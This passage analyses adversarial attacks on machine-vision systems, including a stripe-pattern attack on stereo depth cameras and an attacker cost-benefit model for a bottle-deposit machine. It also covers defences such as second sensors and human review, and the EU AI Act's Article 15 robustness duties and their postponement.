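Suppose the focal length $f$ is 700 pixels and the distance between the cameras $B$ is 0.12 metres. An object 10 metres away shifts by 8.4 pixels between the two images. If the object has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, the software can easily match a stripe with its neighbour. The shift then appears to be 4.4 or 12.4 pixels, and the estimated distance becomes 19.1 or 6.8 metres. Bhupathiraju and colleagues attribute the weakness to the way stereo cameras sample pixels and correct for the position of the lenses. They found that an attacker can use it to control the estimated depth quite finely.

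The tests covered two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo with lidar, and two commercial cameras. On one of the cameras, the attack could make an obstacle seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used self-driving program. Simulations suggested that the attack would work at up to 40 km/h, and existing defences didn't stop it.

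In the driving test, researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, pointed out that the same error can occur without an attacker, for instance when a camera looks at a striped fence. The error is therefore a safety problem as well as a security problem.

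These systems estimate depth rather than assign labels, so the study is not evidence about the robustness of classifiers. But a car may depend on both kinds of system, and adversarial training of its classifier would not protect its depth estimates from the stripes. The researchers' defence recognises repeating patterns and suppresses doubtful depth estimates.

### When an attack pays

An attacker who wants money will compare the expected gain from each use of an attack with its cost. The attack pays if

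$$pG > c + \frac{A}{N} + D + qL.$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the attack works and $G$ is the gain if it does. The computing cost per use is $c$, and $A$ is the fixed cost of access, including the labour of developing the attack, spread over $N$ uses. Delivering the altered input costs $D$, $q$ is the chance of getting caught, and $L$ is the resulting loss.

A hypothetical machine uses a camera to recognise returned bottles and pays a 25-cent deposit for each. An attacker prints labels that make the classifier mistake worthless containers for deposit bottles. All the figures below are assumptions.

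| Term | Assumption | Cents per container |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain, $pG$ | 80% chance of receiving 25 cents | 20 |
| Computation, $c$ | One minute on a rented chip, for a pattern used 10,000 times | 0.0003 |
| Access, $A/N$ | $2,000 of specialist labour, spread over 10,000 containers | 20 |
| Delivery, $D$ | A 3-cent label and 30 seconds of work at $12 an hour | 13 |
| Risk, $qL$ | One chance in 10,000 of losing $500 | 5 |

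The costs add up to 38 cents per container, so the attacker loses 18 cents on each one. Computation doesn't affect the result, since even at 1,000 times the cost it would add only a third of a cent.

Whether the attack can make a profit depends on the cost of delivery. The cost of access per use falls as the number of uses grows, but every container still needs a label and someone to feed it into the machine. After delivery and risk, each container leaves 2 cents to pay back the specialist's $2,000, so breaking even would take 100,000 containers and more than 800 hours at the machine. If the attacker could upload pictures of bottles instead, with no delivery cost, each use would leave 15 cents, and the attack would break even after about 13,300 uses, all of which software could handle.

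Even if an attack is profitable, a thief may choose another kind of fraud. If the machine also accepts a photocopied label from a genuine deposit bottle, the thief gets the same deposit for the same work without needing a specialist.

When the stakes are higher, the risk of getting caught determines whether an attack pays. Suppose that passing a face check releases $5,000 and the attack works 10% of the time, so the expected gain is $500 per attempt. Labour costs $200 per attempt ($2,000 spread over ten attempts) and delivery costs another $20, which leaves $280. If getting caught costs the attacker the equivalent of $20,000, the attack pays only if the chance of getting caught is below 1.4% per attempt.

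The inequality is less useful when attackers don't want money. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples of people fooling a phone app that recognises hot dogs, apparently for amusement. For a vandal or a hostile state, $G$ may be large but impossible to estimate, so an operator facing such attackers should rely more on limiting the damage than on making attacks unprofitable.

### What the low cost of attacks does imply

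The computing needed to train a model does not protect it from attack, and keeping its weights secret gives only limited protection. Secrecy is still worth having because it raises $A$ and often lowers $p$, especially for small perturbations and physical attacks. But attackers can use surrogate models or queries instead of the weights, and secrecy gives no protection once someone leaks or extracts them. An operator should therefore know how the system would perform against an attacker who has the weights.

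One perturbation may work on many copies of a model. If 5,000 deposit machines run the same classifier, a label that fools one will probably fool the rest, which increases $N$ without increasing $A$. Installing different classifiers on the machines would help only partly. Vassilev and colleagues note that some universal perturbations, which work on most pictures, also fool networks with other designs.

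Wide reuse also helps the operator, because a fixed pattern is easy to collect and study. Gilmer and colleagues explain that a defender has a considerable advantage when the attacker has to move first, since the defender can train a new model on samples of the attack. An operator who can update every machine within a day may therefore limit $N$ more effectively than one who installs a somewhat more robust classifier and leaves it unchanged for years. The attacker can respond with a new pattern, but developing it takes more work.

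Operators can test their own models as cheaply as attackers can. They already have the weights, pay no query fees and run no risk of getting caught. Running the full AutoAttack on 1,000 images takes about 8.8 million forward passes through a ResNet-50, or 2.5% of the computation used to train it. At the speed and price assumed earlier, this takes about 46 minutes and costs about $1.50. The test should also include crude changes, such as cropping or blurring images, covering objects and adding stripes, because real attackers are more likely to try those.

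### Measures beyond the classifier

A second sensor helps if the attack on the camera doesn't affect it. A printed label changes how a container looks but not how much it weighs. If a scale in the deposit machine lets through only one in ten of the attacker's containers, independently of the camera, the chance of success falls from 80% to 8%. The expected gain is then 2 cents, far less than the 13-cent cost of delivery. The scale adds little if the attacker can easily find containers of the right weight. The second lens of a stereo camera also adds little protection, since both lenses see the same misleading stripes. Adding lidar doesn't guarantee safety either. The University of Florida says the researchers found the same basic weakness across the sensors, algorithms and models they tested, including the model that combines stereo with lidar.

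Human review works particularly well against small perturbations, because people usually still see the correct object, but it is hard to choose what to review. The phishing detector sent analysts the pages it was uncertain about, and Apruzzese and colleagues count about 9,000 such pages in July 2022 alone. Analysts would never see an attack that made the detector confidently wrong. Also reviewing a random sample would catch some of these attacks. If random checks raised the deposit thief's chance of getting caught from one in 10,000 to one in 2,000, the risk alone would cost the thief 25 cents per container, more than the expected gain.

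An operator can also limit what a single label can trigger. If each customer is limited to 200 containers a day, the thief who needs 100,000 containers to break even would take 500 days. A bank can delay a large payment until someone has looked at the cheque. Gilmer and colleagues point out that self-driving cars already have to cope with intersections where the stop sign has blown over or was never put up, so a car that handles those cases safely will also be safer when someone hides a sign.

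Such limits can also have drawbacks. A car could ignore any obstacle it has detected for less than a second, which would defeat a half-second attack like the one on the stereo camera. But at 40 km/h, it would travel 11 metres in that second before reacting to a real obstacle.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk, such as certain biometric systems and safety components of regulated products. A deposit machine's container classifier would probably not count as high-risk.

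The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives, and their instructions must state their accuracy. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which developers may achieve through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. They must also resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, their defences must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use adversarial examples.

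The article describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model err, and doesn't require them to be small or hard to notice. A wig or a striped board could therefore count, as could a perturbation within 8/255. The article sets no value of ε and no minimum robust accuracy, but requires technical solutions to suit the circumstances and the risks. A developer who reports only an AutoAttack score would leave much of this unaddressed, while second sensors and fail-safe plans fit the text well.

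These rules do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards were late. The date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include the biometric systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally doesn't have to meet the new requirements unless its design changes significantly.

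Article 15 will not apply directly to the products in Section B of Annex I, which include motor vehicles and aircraft. The Act leaves the detailed requirements for these products to the laws for each sector. Its best-known clause on adversarial examples therefore doesn't directly cover stop-sign recognition in a car. The 2026 law also moved machinery into Section B, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

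It is also unclear how a developer will show compliance. A system that meets an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management. The others were still in development. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. identify shortcomings in the provisions and a gap between their legal terms and the language of machine-learning research. Under Article 15, the Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Until those exist, a developer has to justify the chosen level of protection with a threat model for the particular system.
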